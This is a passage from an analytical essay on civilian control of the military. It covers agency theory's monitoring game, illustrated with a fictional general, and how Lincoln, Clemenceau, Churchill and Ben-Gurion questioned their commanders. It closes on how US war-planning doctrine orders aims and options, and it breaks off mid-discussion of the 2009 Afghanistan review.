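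Suppose Velden's general gains 10 points if he gets his offensive and loses 60 if he is dismissed. If the cabinet detects a false estimate, it has a 50 percent chance of dismissing him. Ministers who read only the summary have a 20 percent chance of detecting it, so his expected punishment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60, or 6 points. That is less than he gains from the offensive, so he inflates his estimate. If ministers question his staff about every assumption, the chance of detection rises to 60 percent and the expected punishment to 18 points, so he reports honestly. But if he is so popular that the chance of dismissal is only 10 percent, the expected punishment falls to 3.6 points. Even certain detection would raise it only to 6, so he would lie however closely the cabinet questioned his staff.

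Intrusive monitoring is therefore worthwhile only under certain conditions. The general's preferences must differ enough from the cabinet's that he would otherwise shirk. Monitoring must make shirking much more likely to be detected, and he must believe he could be punished for it. The harm that the cabinet avoids must also outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring, which include the time it takes ministers and any damage they do by controlling matters they don't understand.

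Feaver used the model to explain a change in American civil-military relations. By Owens's account of the book, civilians monitored intrusively during the Cold War and the military mostly worked, partly because President Truman had fired Douglas MacArthur, who was far more popular than Truman. In the 1990s civilians still monitored intrusively, but the military shirked more because the two sides' preferences had moved further apart and officers didn't expect President Clinton to punish someone as prominent as Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Owens muddles this account by also saying that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. Sulmasy and Yoo side with Feaver, and point out that civilians even picked bombing targets in Kosovo.

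The explanation is plausible, but nobody can directly measure how likely a general thinks punishment is. An analyst who already knows that the general shirked can always suppose he expected to get away with it. The game also takes the chance of punishment as given. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) tries to explain when civilians punish. It compares MacArthur's insubordination with Powell's resistance to letting gay people serve openly.

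Cohen's questioning is one of several ways civilians can monitor officers. They can also screen officers before promoting them, rely on journalists and think tanks to report problems, hold hearings, or take back authority they have delegated. They can even offer to watch less closely as a reward for good behaviour. Huntington's bargain then becomes one of these options, and civilians can withdraw it if officers abuse it.

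Civilians and officers may keep bargaining even when monitoring becomes easier. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) argued that as officers see their autonomy disappearing, they can be expected to bargain more over the resources a president commits to a crisis. A Velden general whose every move appears on a screen in the cabinet room may try to secure more brigades before he starts.

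The game leaves out one benefit of asking questions. Its civilians already know what they want, so they monitor only to find out whether officers are doing it. The minister who asked about the 6,000 casualties had an honest general, but still learned that the cabinet could keep sixteen villages with less than half the casualties. Questioning can therefore be worthwhile even when every officer is loyal, and the game's conditions for intrusive monitoring do not account for this.

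### The right to be wrong

Sometimes the general will answer every question honestly, and the cabinet will still choose a plan he considers foolish. He may be right. *Agency Theory* quotes Feaver's view that "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong". Citizens elect people to make public decisions, including those on which experts know more. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver as saying that less expert civilians are "still rightfully in charge". A general who secretly corrects the cabinet's mistake takes the decision away from the people voters can remove.

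Feaver wants officers to argue strenuously against foolish adventures before they obey, but he thinks even "foolish working" serves a republic better than "enlightened shirking". Connelly similarly thinks officers may challenge political objectives but not ignore them. At the December 2006 meeting, the Army's chief of staff questioned whether Bush had enough political time left for the surge. Connelly considers this at most a minor breach of protocol, because the general didn't insist that his political judgement was better than the president's.

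The right to be wrong concerns authority, so a cabinet that never asked about the northern pass has as much right to choose as one that spent a week on it. The principle does not help leaders choose well, and it can be hard on the people who carry out their mistakes. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) reviewed thirty years of American experience and concluded that the principle had strained military professionalism. He now wants scholars to emphasise norms that build trust between civilian leaders and the military.

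### Does questioning damage trust?

Officers may take constant questions as a sign that their leaders doubt them. They might then stop volunteering bad news, or wait for approval before doing anything. Agency theory could make this worse because it encourages civilians to presume that officers will want to shirk, which an honest general has good reason to resent. Owens, who supported civilian control, feared that its return under Rumsfeld could leave the military "dispirited and demoralized."

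Cohen accepts that there will be friction and doesn't see it as a problem in itself. He is more suspicious of harmony. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam for four years, wrote that he had never known a more thoughtful and considerate man than President Johnson. Cohen takes the compliment as evidence that neither man was managing the relationship properly. He also blames some of the officers' resentment on the normal theory. Officers who have heard all their careers that politicians will leave them alone are bound to feel wronged when a politician asks about a plan. Military schools could prepare them for such questions, though he concedes that even a well-run dialogue causes discontent.

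Connelly answers that officers already live with unequal dialogues. Captains argue with colonels and colonels with generals, and the Army's manual on operations calls for candid exchanges where people disagree, so a minister's questions should feel less foreign to officers than they sometimes claim. He regards candour as a sign of respect, provided both sides share what they know and don't attack each other's motives. He also warns that leaks ruin the exchange. Before the Iraq war, Rumsfeld stopped cabinet members from keeping copies of the planning briefings because he had seen similar documents reach the press within hours, and this left his colleagues with less to ask him about.

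These are reasonable answers about trust, though Connelly's is partly circular because he thinks candid dialogue both depends on trust and creates it. Neither man has much evidence about initiative. Cohen's best reply is that the meddling should be selective. A minister who asks about the northern pass and ignores the patrol timetable leaves most decisions to the officers. But the minister can't always know beforehand which details matter politically, so he will waste some of the general's time on questions that turn out not to matter.

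## What Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion asked, and what changed

Cohen's four statesmen left enough letters, minutes and telegrams to check what each man asked, what the officers answered and what changed afterwards. Questions can change how a war is fought, including the plan and the choice of commander. The stronger claim is that the answers also lead a leader to revise the war aim. Few leaders have questioned officers more persistently than these four, so their papers are a natural place to look for changed aims.

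### Lincoln's five questions

In the winter of 1861 to 1862 General George McClellan drilled the Army of the Potomac, the Union's main force in the east, in its camps around Washington. A Confederate army held Manassas and Centreville, about 25 miles away. In Smithsonian magazine's *Lincoln as Commander in Chief*, the historian James McPherson recounts that Lincoln, who had been reading military history, proposed his own plan in December. Part of the army would pretend to attack from the front while the rest moved up the Occoquan valley, got behind the Confederates and cut their railway. McClellan wanted instead to carry the army by water to Urbana, on the Rappahannock River, and march on Richmond, the Confederate capital.

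At the end of January Lincoln ordered the army to follow his own plan. When McClellan asked whether the order was final, Lincoln let him object in writing. *42 Series I Volume V- Serial 5*, a page of the two armies' official records, reprints a note that Lincoln also sent him on 3 February. In it Lincoln promised to give up his plan gladly if McClellan could answer five questions. Did McClellan's plan not take far more time and money? How did it make victory more certain? How did it make victory more valuable? Would victory not be worth less, since the plan, unlike Lincoln's, broke no great line of the enemy's communications? And would retreat not be harder if the army lost?

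Each question is about a difference between two plans. Together they cover most of what a decision-maker needs to compare the plans: what each would require giving up, how likely it is to work, how much success is worth and how bad failure would be.

McClellan replied in a long letter to the secretary of war, *Major General George B. McClellan to Edwin M. Stanton, February 3, 1862*. He argued that rain had made the roads near Washington impassable, so nobody could fix a date for an advance on Manassas, whereas he could collect the boats for Urbana within thirty days. He gave no total cost, though he thought that sending the cavalry partly overland would save shipping for about 10,000 horses. He wrote that victory at Manassas was "by no means certain" and would win little beyond the battlefield, because the Confederates could fall back and fight again. Landing at Urbana would put his army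 three marches from Richmond. Taking the city would give the Union the enemy's capital and supplies and force the Confederates to abandon Tennessee and North Carolina. If his army lost, it could retreat down the peninsula to Fort Monroe while the navy covered its flanks.

McPherson writes that McClellan brushed the questions off. That seems harsh, since the letter deals with all of them except the money. McClellan reported that he had prepared the letter as an objection to Lincoln's order and had not yet submitted it when the five questions came, which would explain why he never took them up one by one. A worse weakness in his argument was that he assumed the Confederates would stay at Manassas until his landing forced them to leave, and none of Lincoln's questions covered what would happen if they moved first.

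McClellan's division commanders voted eight to four for his plan, and Lincoln reluctantly gave way. Before McClellan moved, the Confederate commander, Joseph Johnston, withdrew behind the Rappahannock, largely to escape the kind of manoeuvre Lincoln had proposed. McClellan shifted his campaign to the peninsula between the York and James rivers, where he used 70,000 men to besiege a line held by fewer than 17,000 Confederates. When Lincoln telegraphed to urge him to break the line at once, McClellan told his wife he had been tempted to reply that the president should come and do it himself.

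So Lincoln asked good questions, received fairly full answers, and then deferred to a vote among the general's subordinates. The plan changed because the enemy moved. In November, Lincoln removed McClellan from command of the Army of the Potomac. McClellan had ended his letter by saying that he, Lincoln and Stanton all wished to end the war as promptly as their means allowed, but neither side raised the aim of the war by asking the other what sort of country victory should produce. McClellan hinted at his own answer when he listed, among the benefits of his plan, forcing the slaves to work for the Union army instead of the Confederate one.

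### How ending slavery became a condition of peace

McClellan returned to the subject that summer, after the Confederates had driven him back from Richmond. He set out his views in a confidential letter of 7 July 1862, *General George B. McClellan to President Abraham Lincoln, on the Pennisula Campaign*, which he admitted went beyond his official duties. He wanted a war against armies, not against the population. He wrote that the government should not contemplate the "forcible abolition of slavery" for a moment, and that a declaration of radical views on slavery would "rapidly disintegrate our present Armies". But he thought the government could free all the slaves in a particular state out of military necessity if it compensated the owners, and that in Missouri this was only a matter of time.

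This was candid military advice about a political aim, and it included a prediction. By McClellan's account, Lincoln read the letter and made no comment. About two weeks later, he told his cabinet that he intended to proclaim freedom for slaves in the rebelling states. According to Smithsonian magazine, he called emancipation "a military necessity, absolutely necessary to the preservation of the Union".

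In April 1864 Lincoln explained how he had reached that view in his *Letter to Albert G. Hodges*, a Kentucky newspaper editor. Early in the war he had stopped two generals from freeing slaves in their areas, and had objected when his first secretary of war suggested arming black men, because he did not yet think either step indispensable. In March, May and July 1862 he urged the slave states that had stayed in the Union to accept compensated emancipation. They refused, and he concluded that he must either surrender the Union or free and arm the slaves. He chose the second, though he was not entirely confident that it would work. After more than a year he counted a gain of about 130,000 soldiers, seamen and labourers and no loss of white troops. He was defending his own policy and had reason to present the figures favourably, but the armies plainly had not disintegrated as McClellan had predicted.

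In August 1862, Lincoln treated emancipation as a means of saving the Union. He told the editor Horace Greeley that he would free all the slaves, some of them or none, depending on which would save it. On 18 July 1864, he wrote an open letter inviting peace proposals, in which he asked for "the integrity of the whole Union, and the abandonment of slavery" (reprinted in Smithsonian Associates' *A Nation in the Balance Documents*). By then, ending slavery had become part of the war aim.

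In a letter to another editor, Charles Robinson, dated 17 August 1864, Lincoln argued that naming those two terms did not mean he would refuse to consider anything less. If Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, wanted to know how Lincoln would answer an offer of reunion that left slavery out, Lincoln wrote, "let him try me". He seems never to have sent this letter. On 22 August Henry Raymond, a leading supporter, warned him that he was losing the election, partly because voters suspected that slavery alone stood in the way of peace. Raymond wanted him to offer Davis peace on the sole condition that the South accept the Constitution, but Lincoln did not make the offer.

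In the same letter to Robinson, Lincoln best explained why he could hardly go back on emancipation. Black soldiers had staked their lives on a promise of freedom, he argued, so breaking it would be treachery. It would also lose the war, because those soldiers would leave and no new ones would come. Emancipation had begun as a way to win, but once the Union depended on the people it had freed, Lincoln could no longer bargain their freedom away. A government can acquire a war aim in this way without deliberately choosing one.

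Some historians deny that the purpose of the war changed. James Oakes argues in *Freedom National* that Republicans meant to destroy slavery from the start. Claremont Review of Books' *A review of Freedom National* summarises his evidence, including a War Department instruction of August 1861 that told commanders to free slaves who came within Union lines if their masters were disloyal. Oakes calls it "historical mythology" to say that the purpose shifted from reunion to abolition when Lincoln issued the final proclamation on 1 January 1863. The Civil War Monitor's *Freedom National (2012)* contrasts him with Gary Gallagher, who holds that Northerners fought mainly for the Union and embraced emancipation only as a means, once it seemed necessary for victory.

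Both may be right about motives, which differed from one Northerner to another. The changes in the government's terms for peace are easier to date. In 1861 Congress declared that it did not intend to interfere with the established institutions of the Southern states. By the summer of 1864 Lincoln was publicly asking the South to abandon slavery, and Republicans were trying to abolish it by constitutional amendment. Claremont's reviewer notes that by the end of the war the wartime measures had in practice freed no more than a seventh of the country's four million slaves, so the amendment went well beyond what the armies needed.

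What Lincoln learned about how to win therefore helped change his war aims. But he learned it from failed campaigns, the border states' refusals and the men who enlisted, not from his leading general, who had advised him against the change.

### What Lincoln knew of Grant's plans

Defenders of the normal theory like to cite Lincoln's *Letter To General Grant*, written on 30 April 1864, shortly before the spring campaign. Lincoln told Ulysses Grant, his new general in chief, "The particulars of your plans I neither know, or seek to know." He said he did not want to impose any restraints on Grant and offered whatever help he could give. The New York Review of Books describes Cohen's four leaders as men who never considered letting command pass to their military subordinates. Taken alone, the letter looks like a clear exception to that description.

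Lincoln knew more about Grant's plans in 1864 than his lack of questions suggests. His secretary John Hay wrote in his diary (reprinted in Civil War Notebook, 2017) that Grant's movements and plans had powerfully reminded the president of a suggestion he had made constantly to two earlier generals, Don Carlos Buell and Henry Halleck. In January 1862 Lincoln had told both men that the Union had more soldiers but the Confederates could concentrate theirs faster, so the Union should threaten several points at once and attack whichever one the enemy weakened. When Lincoln proposed a joint campaign, Halleck replied that every military authority he had read condemned such operations. Lincoln had read some of those authorities himself, including Halleck. By 1864 he had a general who agreed with him, so he had less reason to ask about the particulars.

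Lincoln also kept intervening. In July a Confederate force under Jubal Early approached Washington while Grant was besieging Petersburg, Virginia. Lincoln suggested in a telegram that Grant leave enough men to hold his position and bring the rest north himself. "This is what I think, upon your suggestion, and is not an order", he added, according to the official records (*121 Series I Volume XL-III Serial 82*). Grant sent troops but stayed where he was because he thought leaving would have a bad effect. Lincoln let the decision stand.

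Early escaped, and the Union still had no single commander to pursue him. Lincoln and Grant discussed the problem at an unpublicised meeting at Fort Monroe on 31 July. According to American Heritage, Grant also got a full picture there of the political demands of an election year. Grant then asked for Philip Sheridan to take command and follow the enemy "to the death". Lincoln replied on 3 August that this was exactly right, but that nobody in Washington had any such idea (*582 Series I Volume XXXVII-II Serial 71*). He warned that it would not happen "unless you watch it every day and hour and force it".

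Grant telegraphed at noon the next day that he would start for Washington in two hours (*681 Series I Volume XLIII-I Serial 90*). Parker (2002), reviewing Cohen's book in *Fighting Men*, says Grant spent the first week of August in Washington being briefed by Lincoln, but the telegram rules this out. Sheridan had the command within days. Two weeks later, when Grant refused to loosen his hold on Petersburg, Lincoln agreed with him and told him to "hold on with a bull-dog grip" (*Telegram from Abraham Lincoln to Lt. Gen. Ulysses Grant at City Point*).

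In these messages, Lincoln accepted Grant's strategy, left him the details, and stepped in where Washington's own command arrangements were about to defeat it. His intervention changed a commander but not the aim of the war. In March 1865 he ordered Grant not to confer with the Confederate general Robert E. Lee except about the surrender of Lee's army or some minor, purely military matter, and kept every political question for himself. Huntington could have accepted that order without much difficulty, because it divides military from political business as he recommended, although Lincoln alone decided where the division fell.

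### Clemenceau, Foch and Pétain

Georges Clemenceau became premier of France in November 1917, aged 76, a few months after mutinies in the French army. He spent about a day a week at the front, talking to soldiers in the trenches and generals in their châteaux. Parker explains that Clemenceau's work as a doctor and journalist had taught him the value of observing people directly. Cohen grants that the visits looked inefficient, but thinks they may have been Clemenceau's most powerful way of getting information and influencing events.

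Clemenceau needed the information because his two senior generals disagreed about how to stop the German offensive that everyone expected in 1918. Philippe Pétain, who commanded the French army, wanted a defence in depth. A thin line of troops would hold the forward trenches, where the German bombardment would be heaviest, and the army would fight its main battle at a second position farther back. Ferdinand Foch was reluctant to give up French soil and wanted to return to the attack as soon as possible. Cohen uses the dispute as an example of a disagreement between experts that a civilian had to settle.

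Clemenceau kept both Foch and Pétain and used each for what he did best. He secured the supreme Allied command for Foch during the German offensive of March 1918 and left Pétain at the head of the French army. Washington Monthly credits Clemenceau with insisting on the new defensive positions in depth, although the doctrine was Pétain's. Clemenceau also reviewed the choice of generals down to division level, which he considered the key level of command.

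This did not make every general comply. On the Chemin des Dames, a ridge north-east of Paris, General Denis Duchêne packed his troops into the forward trenches despite Pétain's instructions. On 27 May German guns shattered them there, and the German army reached the river Marne within days. Clemenceau defended Foch and Pétain in parliament and removed Duchêne. On 15 July a French army east of Reims, which had thinned out its front line as Pétain wanted, stopped the Germans with far smaller losses. The dispute changed how the French army fought but not France's aims, which included driving out the German army and recovering Alsace and Lorraine.

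The argument over the Rhine came after the armistice, and this time France's aim changed. Foch believed that France would be safe only if the Allies held the river permanently and Germany lost control of the land west of it. Clemenceau took a similar demand to the peace conference in early 1919. President Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, refused it and offered treaties promising to defend France against German attack. Clemenceau accepted these along with an Allied occupation of the Rhineland for up to fifteen years.

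Foch thought the settlement a disaster. According to Parker, he appealed to the president of the Republic, organised a press campaign against his own government, called the treaty a surrender and even treason, and threatened to resign unless military experts vetted it. Clemenceau let him know he would accept the resignation, and Foch backed down.

The French aim had shrunk from permanent control of the Rhine to a temporary occupation and an alliance. Clemenceau accepted less because France's allies pressed him to, not because he had questioned a military plan and found that it demanded too much. Foch advised the larger aim throughout. The episode is therefore better evidence about who had the final say than about how questioning a plan changes an aim. It also shows how badly a civilian's choice can turn out, because the American Senate never approved the guarantee and the British promise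 lapsed with it.

### Churchill and his Chiefs of Staff

Winston Churchill asked more questions than any of the others. Parker quotes a member of his secretariat who compared Churchill's notes to a searchlight that might at any moment come to rest on anyone in the administration, however junior.

One of Churchill's best-known inquiries concerned VICTOR, a January 1941 exercise in which the army's Home Forces rehearsed the defence of Britain. The staff assumed that five German divisions had landed in Norfolk against heavy opposition and were all in action within 48 hours. On 30 March Churchill asked how the staff had worked this out. He wanted to know how many ships had carried the divisions, what warships had escorted them, and how many men and vehicles had landed in the first twelve hours. He also asked what losses they had assumed for the Germans and who controlled the air over the beaches.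 He then asked the same officers to plan a British landing of the same size on the French coast, assuming that the Germans controlled the Channel. If they thought this impossible, they would have to explain how Germany had managed it in the exercise.

General Alan Brooke, who commanded Home Forces, sent figures, and Churchill questioned those as well. The generous assumptions were reasonable for training, because defenders can't practise against an enemy who never lands. But they would have been misleading as an estimate of the danger. The government badly needed such an estimate that spring, because any tank it kept in England for fear of invasion could not go to Egypt. In April Churchill pressed for a convoy to carry nearly 300 tanks through the Mediterranean. In May General John Dill, the professional head of the army, warned him against putting Egypt ahead of the security of Britain.

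It's hard to say how far the exchange over VICTOR affected these decisions. Churchill already doubted that an invasion was likely, so he may have been looking for support for that view. Brooke did not suffer for arguing back, since Churchill chose him to succeed Dill at the end of the year. But he found Churchill's questions exhausting for the rest of the war, and Cohen describes the complaints about Churchill in Brooke's published diaries as verging at times on hysteria.

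Churchill handled his most important statement of war aims differently. At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, he and Roosevelt considered demanding unconditional surrender. Churchill telegraphed his War Cabinet for its opinion and suggested leaving Italy out, hoping to encourage an Italian collapse. The ministers preferred to include Italy, and Roosevelt announced the demand to reporters on 24 January. The British and American chiefs of staff attended the conference but spent their time on where to fight next. They made no formal study of how much longer the war might last, or how many more soldiers might die, if the enemy had no terms to accept.

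This case should trouble anyone who believes the stronger claim. Churchill had demanded to know how many lorries were in an imaginary invasion, yet he agreed to an aim covering the whole war without asking his staff what it would require. There were political reasons to act quickly, including the need to reassure the Soviet Union that its allies would not make a separate peace. The Allies later made concessions to Italy and Japan, but these don't show that his questions changed the aim.

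In 1944 the Chiefs of Staff did most of the questioning. Churchill wanted Britain to fight Japan from the Indian Ocean, beginning with a landing on the northern tip of Sumatra. His aims were political as well as military. Japan had humiliated Britain by taking Singapore in 1942, and he wanted Britain to retake its lost colonies by force rather than receive them from the Americans at a peace conference. The Chiefs wanted to send a fleet to join the main American advance in the Pacific. They objected that the Sumatra landing needed shipping and landing craft that Britain could not spare while still fighting Germany.

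The argument lasted for months. In March Churchill asked Roosevelt whether any operation in the Pacific would suffer before the summer of 1945 if no British fleet arrived. Roosevelt said none would, and on 20 March Churchill sent the chiefs a formal ruling in favour of the Indian Ocean. Brooke wrote in his diary that the three chiefs would do better to resign than accept it. The chiefs did not resign or give in, and both sides looked for compromises through the summer. At Quebec in September Churchill himself offered Roosevelt a British fleet for the Pacific, and Roosevelt accepted. British and Indian troops kept fighting in Burma, but the landing on Sumatra never took place.

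General Hastings Ismay, who served both Churchill and the chiefs, later claimed that the prime minister never overruled his military advisers during the war "on a purely military question". Churchill's ruling of March 1944 comes close to a counterexample. Ismay's claim survives if that question was partly political, but the same defence would excuse almost any overruling. It counts more in Churchill's favour that his officers kept arguing after he had ruled, and that he eventually agreed to most of what they wanted.

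Historians disagree about how good a strategist Churchill was. Washington Monthly accepts Cohen's view that he got the big decisions right. The New York Review of Books was dismissive of two hostile British accounts but welcomed the Israeli historian Tuvia Ben-Moshe's work as serious revision. Churchill's critics can fairly cite the dispute over Japan. That dispute also suggests that dialogue can protect a country from its leader's bad plans as well as its generals', provided the leader accepts losing some of the arguments. The British fleet moved to a different ocean, but Churchill still wanted Singapore back and gave up only his preferred way of retaking it.

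### Ben-Gurion's study and his cabinet's vote

At the end of 1946 David Ben-Gurion took charge of defence for the Jewish community in British-ruled Palestine. He had little military experience, according to the second part of Parker's review. In the spring of 1947 he put most of his other work aside to study the Haganah, the community's underground army. He interviewed its commanders and filled notebooks with what they told him about their weapons, training and who could lead a large unit in battle.

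The answers worried Ben-Gurion. The Haganah had roughly 10,000 rifles but no artillery or tanks. Many of its commanders were preparing to fight Palestinian Arab militias, as they had in the 1930s. Ben-Gurion expected the regular armies of the neighbouring states to invade once the British left, and a force that could guard villages against raiders would not stop an army with armoured vehicles. He pressed for heavy weapons from abroad, bigger formations, and more authority for officers who had served in the British army during the Second World War.

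Arab armies did invade in May 1948. According to the Ashbrook Center, Ben-Gurion forced his commanders to turn an insurgent force into a conventional one during operations. A reviewer in Opinion Archives' *Where the Buck Stops* says there would have been no Israeli army without him. That probably gives him too much credit, but his study led to large changes in how the Haganah armed and organised itself. He undertook the study to help achieve an independent Jewish state, and the answers did not change that aim.

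The changes also caused bitter quarrels. Commanders from the Palmach, the Haganah's full-time strike force, resented Ben-Gurion for favouring men with British training. In July 1948 a committee of ministers looked into senior officers' complaints about his interference and proposed to limit his powers. He threatened to resign, and the ministers gave way.

Ben-Gurion's ministers did not give way in September. On the 26th, during a truce, he asked the cabinet to approve an offensive against the Arab Legion, the British-officered army of Transjordan. Arab fighters had just killed a group of Israeli soldiers near Latrun, on the road to Jerusalem, and he hoped to take that area and much of the southern West Bank. The ministers worried about how Britain and the United Nations would react. Jewish extremists had murdered the UN mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem nine days earlier. A narrow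 majority voted against the offensive. In October Israel attacked the Egyptian army in the Negev desert instead, and Ben-Gurion later said that generations would have reason to lament the September vote.

According to Washington Monthly, Cohen thinks Ben-Gurion's great virtue was knowing when to stop, even when he could have occupied more land. That description fits March 1949, when Ben-Gurion refused General Yigal Allon's request to advance to the river Jordan. In September 1948, however, his colleagues had to stop him. Holding the southern West Bank would have been a new territorial aim, and they rejected it after considering the consequences. They came closer than anyone else in these later wars to settling an aim by examining a plan, but they kept their existing aim, and the man they questioned was their own prime minister.

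Reason's *Command Performances* accuses Cohen of limiting his inquiry so that his subjects' reputations rarely suffer. It cites Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, which Cohen treats as an example of Lincoln's "steel". It also questions whether Cohen can fairly ignore Ben-Gurion's sponsorship of Plan Dalet in the spring of 1948. Under that plan, Haganah commanders were to secure the territory of the coming state and could destroy hostile villages or expel their inhabitants. Historians still dispute whether it amounted to a general policy of expulsion. The objection is serious because Cohen argues that even tactical details can be political. If a leader deserves credit for looking into such details, he is also responsible for what he found and allowed.

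### Changed aims and changed means

The table lists a change of means only where it followed from an argument between leaders and officers, an argument among ministers, or something a leader had learned about the war. It lists changes of aim regardless of cause, and the last column gives the cause.

| Episode | Change in plan, forces or commander | Change in war aim | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
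| Lincoln's five questions, 1862 | None; Lincoln yielded to McClellan's plan | None | Vote of the division commanders |
| Emancipation, 1862–64 | Union frees slaves and enlists black soldiers | Ending slavery joins reunion as a peace term | Military failures, border states' refusals, the promise to black soldiers |
| Lincoln and Grant, 1864 | Sheridan takes command against Early | None | Lincoln's warning that Washington would not act |
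| Foch and Pétain, 1918 | Defence in depth; Duchêne loses his command | None | Clemenceau's arbitration and the defeat of 27 May |
| The Rhine, 1919 | None; the fighting had ended | Permanent control becomes a temporary occupation | Pressure from Britain and the United States |
| Exercise VICTOR, 1941 | Uncertain | None | Churchill's doubts about the assumptions |
| Unconditional surrender, 1943 | None | The Allies adopt a stricter public aim | Political agreement without a staff study |
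| Strategy against Japan, 1944 | British fleet goes to the Pacific | None | The chiefs' objections to Churchill's plan |
| Study of the Haganah, 1947 | Heavier weapons and larger units | None | Commanders' answers and the expected invasion |
| Israeli cabinet vote, 1948 | Israel attacks in the Negev instead | None; ministers refuse a larger one | Fear of the diplomatic consequences |

The means changed in six of the ten episodes and the aim in three. Only emancipation supports the stronger claim, and even there Lincoln learned more from the course of the war than from his generals' answers. The count may be low partly because Britain in 1941 and Israel in 1948 were fighting to survive, which left their leaders much less freedom to revise the aim than Velden's cabinet has over twenty villages.

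## Aims first or options first: the order of work in war planning

A leader can revise a war aim in response to a plan only if the plan arrives before the aim is fixed. American war planning often makes this difficult. Military staffs ask for a defined end state, the conditions that should hold when an operation is over, before they produce options, but presidents want to see options and their likely costs before they commit to an end state. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) quotes General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2011 to 2015, as saying that politicians naturally "ask for options first" and work out their objectives from those, while officers naturally do the opposite.

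### Why each side waits for the other

Davidson (2013), in *Civil‐Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making*, argued that these quarrels have deeper causes, though the public usually sees them as clashes between a president and headstrong generals. Officers learn to give advice by first building a very detailed plan, which depends on guidance that civilian leaders don't expect to have to give. The president then receives one thorough plan when he wanted several rough ideas.

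A former planner on the Joint Staff, which serves the chiefs, compared how civilians and officers plan to two ways of studying a book. Civilians read the first chapter, ask questions about it, then do the same for each later chapter. Officers scan the table of contents, find the chapters that bear most on the conclusion, and diagram them in detail. Officers therefore need to know the conclusion before they start.

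Both sides also have sensible reasons for their timing. Feaver and Kohn (2021) explain in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* that officers want an early decision because it leaves more time to prepare. Civilians, especially those closest to the president, put the decision off because he may need to adjust or abandon a commitment if circumstances change. Snow shuts the pass in November, so Velden's general might ask in September whether to prepare for the dam or the whole valley, but the prime minister might want to wait for Karst's reply to a peace offer. She would see his demand for an answer as pressure, while he would see her silence as a delay that will kill soldiers. Feaver and Kohn call such exchanges a "dialogue of the deaf".

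Fear of leaks can prevent planning altogether. A former official told Davidson and colleagues that George W. Bush agonised over whether to intervene against the genocide in Darfur, in western Sudan. His military advisers would not discuss options until they had a formal order to plan. Civilian officials assumed that the press would learn of such an order at once, so they never issued it. Bush therefore had to consider intervening without knowing what it would involve.

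When civilians press for an answer without the usual planning, officers tend to respond very cautiously. A former State Department official complained that the Pentagon offered a choice of "nonintervention or World War III".

Much of this evidence comes from interviews with former officials, who may remember frustrating meetings better than successful ones. But officers and civilians describe the same deadlock, and Collins (2020) reports that a National Defense University study of Iraq and Afghanistan also often found a "broken dialogue".

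### From guidance to an approved plan

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page calls the manual JP 5-0 the keystone document on joint planning. Under the 2011 edition, which Davidson and colleagues describe, the defense secretary first sends a directive to the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Staff refines it and passes it to a combatant command, the headquarters that runs American forces in one region. Planners there do most of the detailed work. Their commander recommends a course of action, sometimes with alternatives, and the Joint Staff checks whether the required forces exist. The secretary then approves the plan, and officials review it regularly.

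The manual also provides for in-progress reviews, meetings where senior civilians discuss a plan with the commander while his staff is still writing it. The table marks these reviews and the other points at which civilians could reconsider the aim.

| Step | Who does the work | Civilian review | Chance to reopen the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Defense secretary, for the president | Civilians write it | They set the aim here, usually before seeing any costs |
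| Refinement | Joint Staff | Little | The chairman can object to an unclear or unsuitable aim |
| Detailed planning | Combatant command | In-progress reviews | Good, if reviewers ask about ends as well as means |
| Recommendation | Combatant commander | The secretary's office compares the courses | Limited, if every course has the same end state |
| Check on forces | Joint Staff | The secretary's office examines the plan in detail | Real but late, after weeks or months of work |
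| Approval | Defense secretary | Final decision | The last formal chance before the plan is ready for use |
| Regular review | All of them | Repeats the earlier checks | Good in peacetime, harder once troops are fighting |

A civilian could ask at many points in the formal sequence whether the aim still makes sense. But by the time a commander presents his recommendation, his staff has built everything around one end state, so a minister or secretary who questions it is asking them to start again.

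Planners also have less time than the sequence requires. They can take weeks to produce a single workable course of action, and often fill out the list of options with less detailed "high" and "low" versions of the one they prefer. In a sudden crisis, they start from an existing plan and compress the steps. If they have no plan for that crisis, the regional commander's staff must improvise one.

Planning is this slow because a full operation plan usually includes calculating which units move when and which supplies must follow them. The broadest kind of plan, called a commander's estimate, explores possible courses of action without that calculation. It is the obvious place to compare several aims with little work, because the staff hasn't yet spent months on one of them.

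The Joint Chiefs moved some way towards options first when they revised the manual in 2017. The summary of changes in *Joint Planning* lists a requirement that combatant commands provide "multiple feasible options". The same edition, in The Lightning Press' *JP 5-0, Joint Planning*, lets the chairman advise on "proposed" objectives and end states, so officers need not treat every aim as settled. Neither provision guarantees that the options will have different aims. A commander who offers three ways to retake the whole valley has met the requirement, even if the cabinet would prefer an option for the dam. Joint doctrine is also only official advice, and since 2019 the Joint Staff has said that the commander's judgement is paramount.

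Dempsey's public letter to the Senate about Syria's civil war is an example of the alternative. It set out five military options, none of them attractive, each with its own end state, costs and risks. Davidson and colleagues admire the letter because it helped politicians judge whether to intervene at all, and many civilians had been waiting for a document that short. But it drew on about two years of continuous crisis planning at the Pentagon, so it doesn't show that a staff could write one in a week.

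### The Afghanistan review of 2009

When Barack Obama took office in January 2009, his commanders already wanted 30,000 more troops for Afghanistan. His advisers doubted the figure. A new review found that 13,000 were needed immediately, and another estimate raised that to 17,000. Obama approved 17,000 and then 4,000 more. Davidson and colleagues think the argument over numbers overshadowed the discussion of strategy.

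In March Obama announced that his goal was to "disrupt, dismantle, and defeat al-Qaeda" and its havens in Pakistan, and to prevent its return to either country. According to The American Interest's *Obama's Failed Legacy in Afghanistan* (2016), the same policy committed the United States to a fully resourced counterinsurgency and to helping build a more capable Afghan government. The aim concerned one terrorist group based mostly in Pakistan, but the method could require years of work in Afghan villages. Obama did not make clear how thoroughly the United States had to defeat the Taliban.

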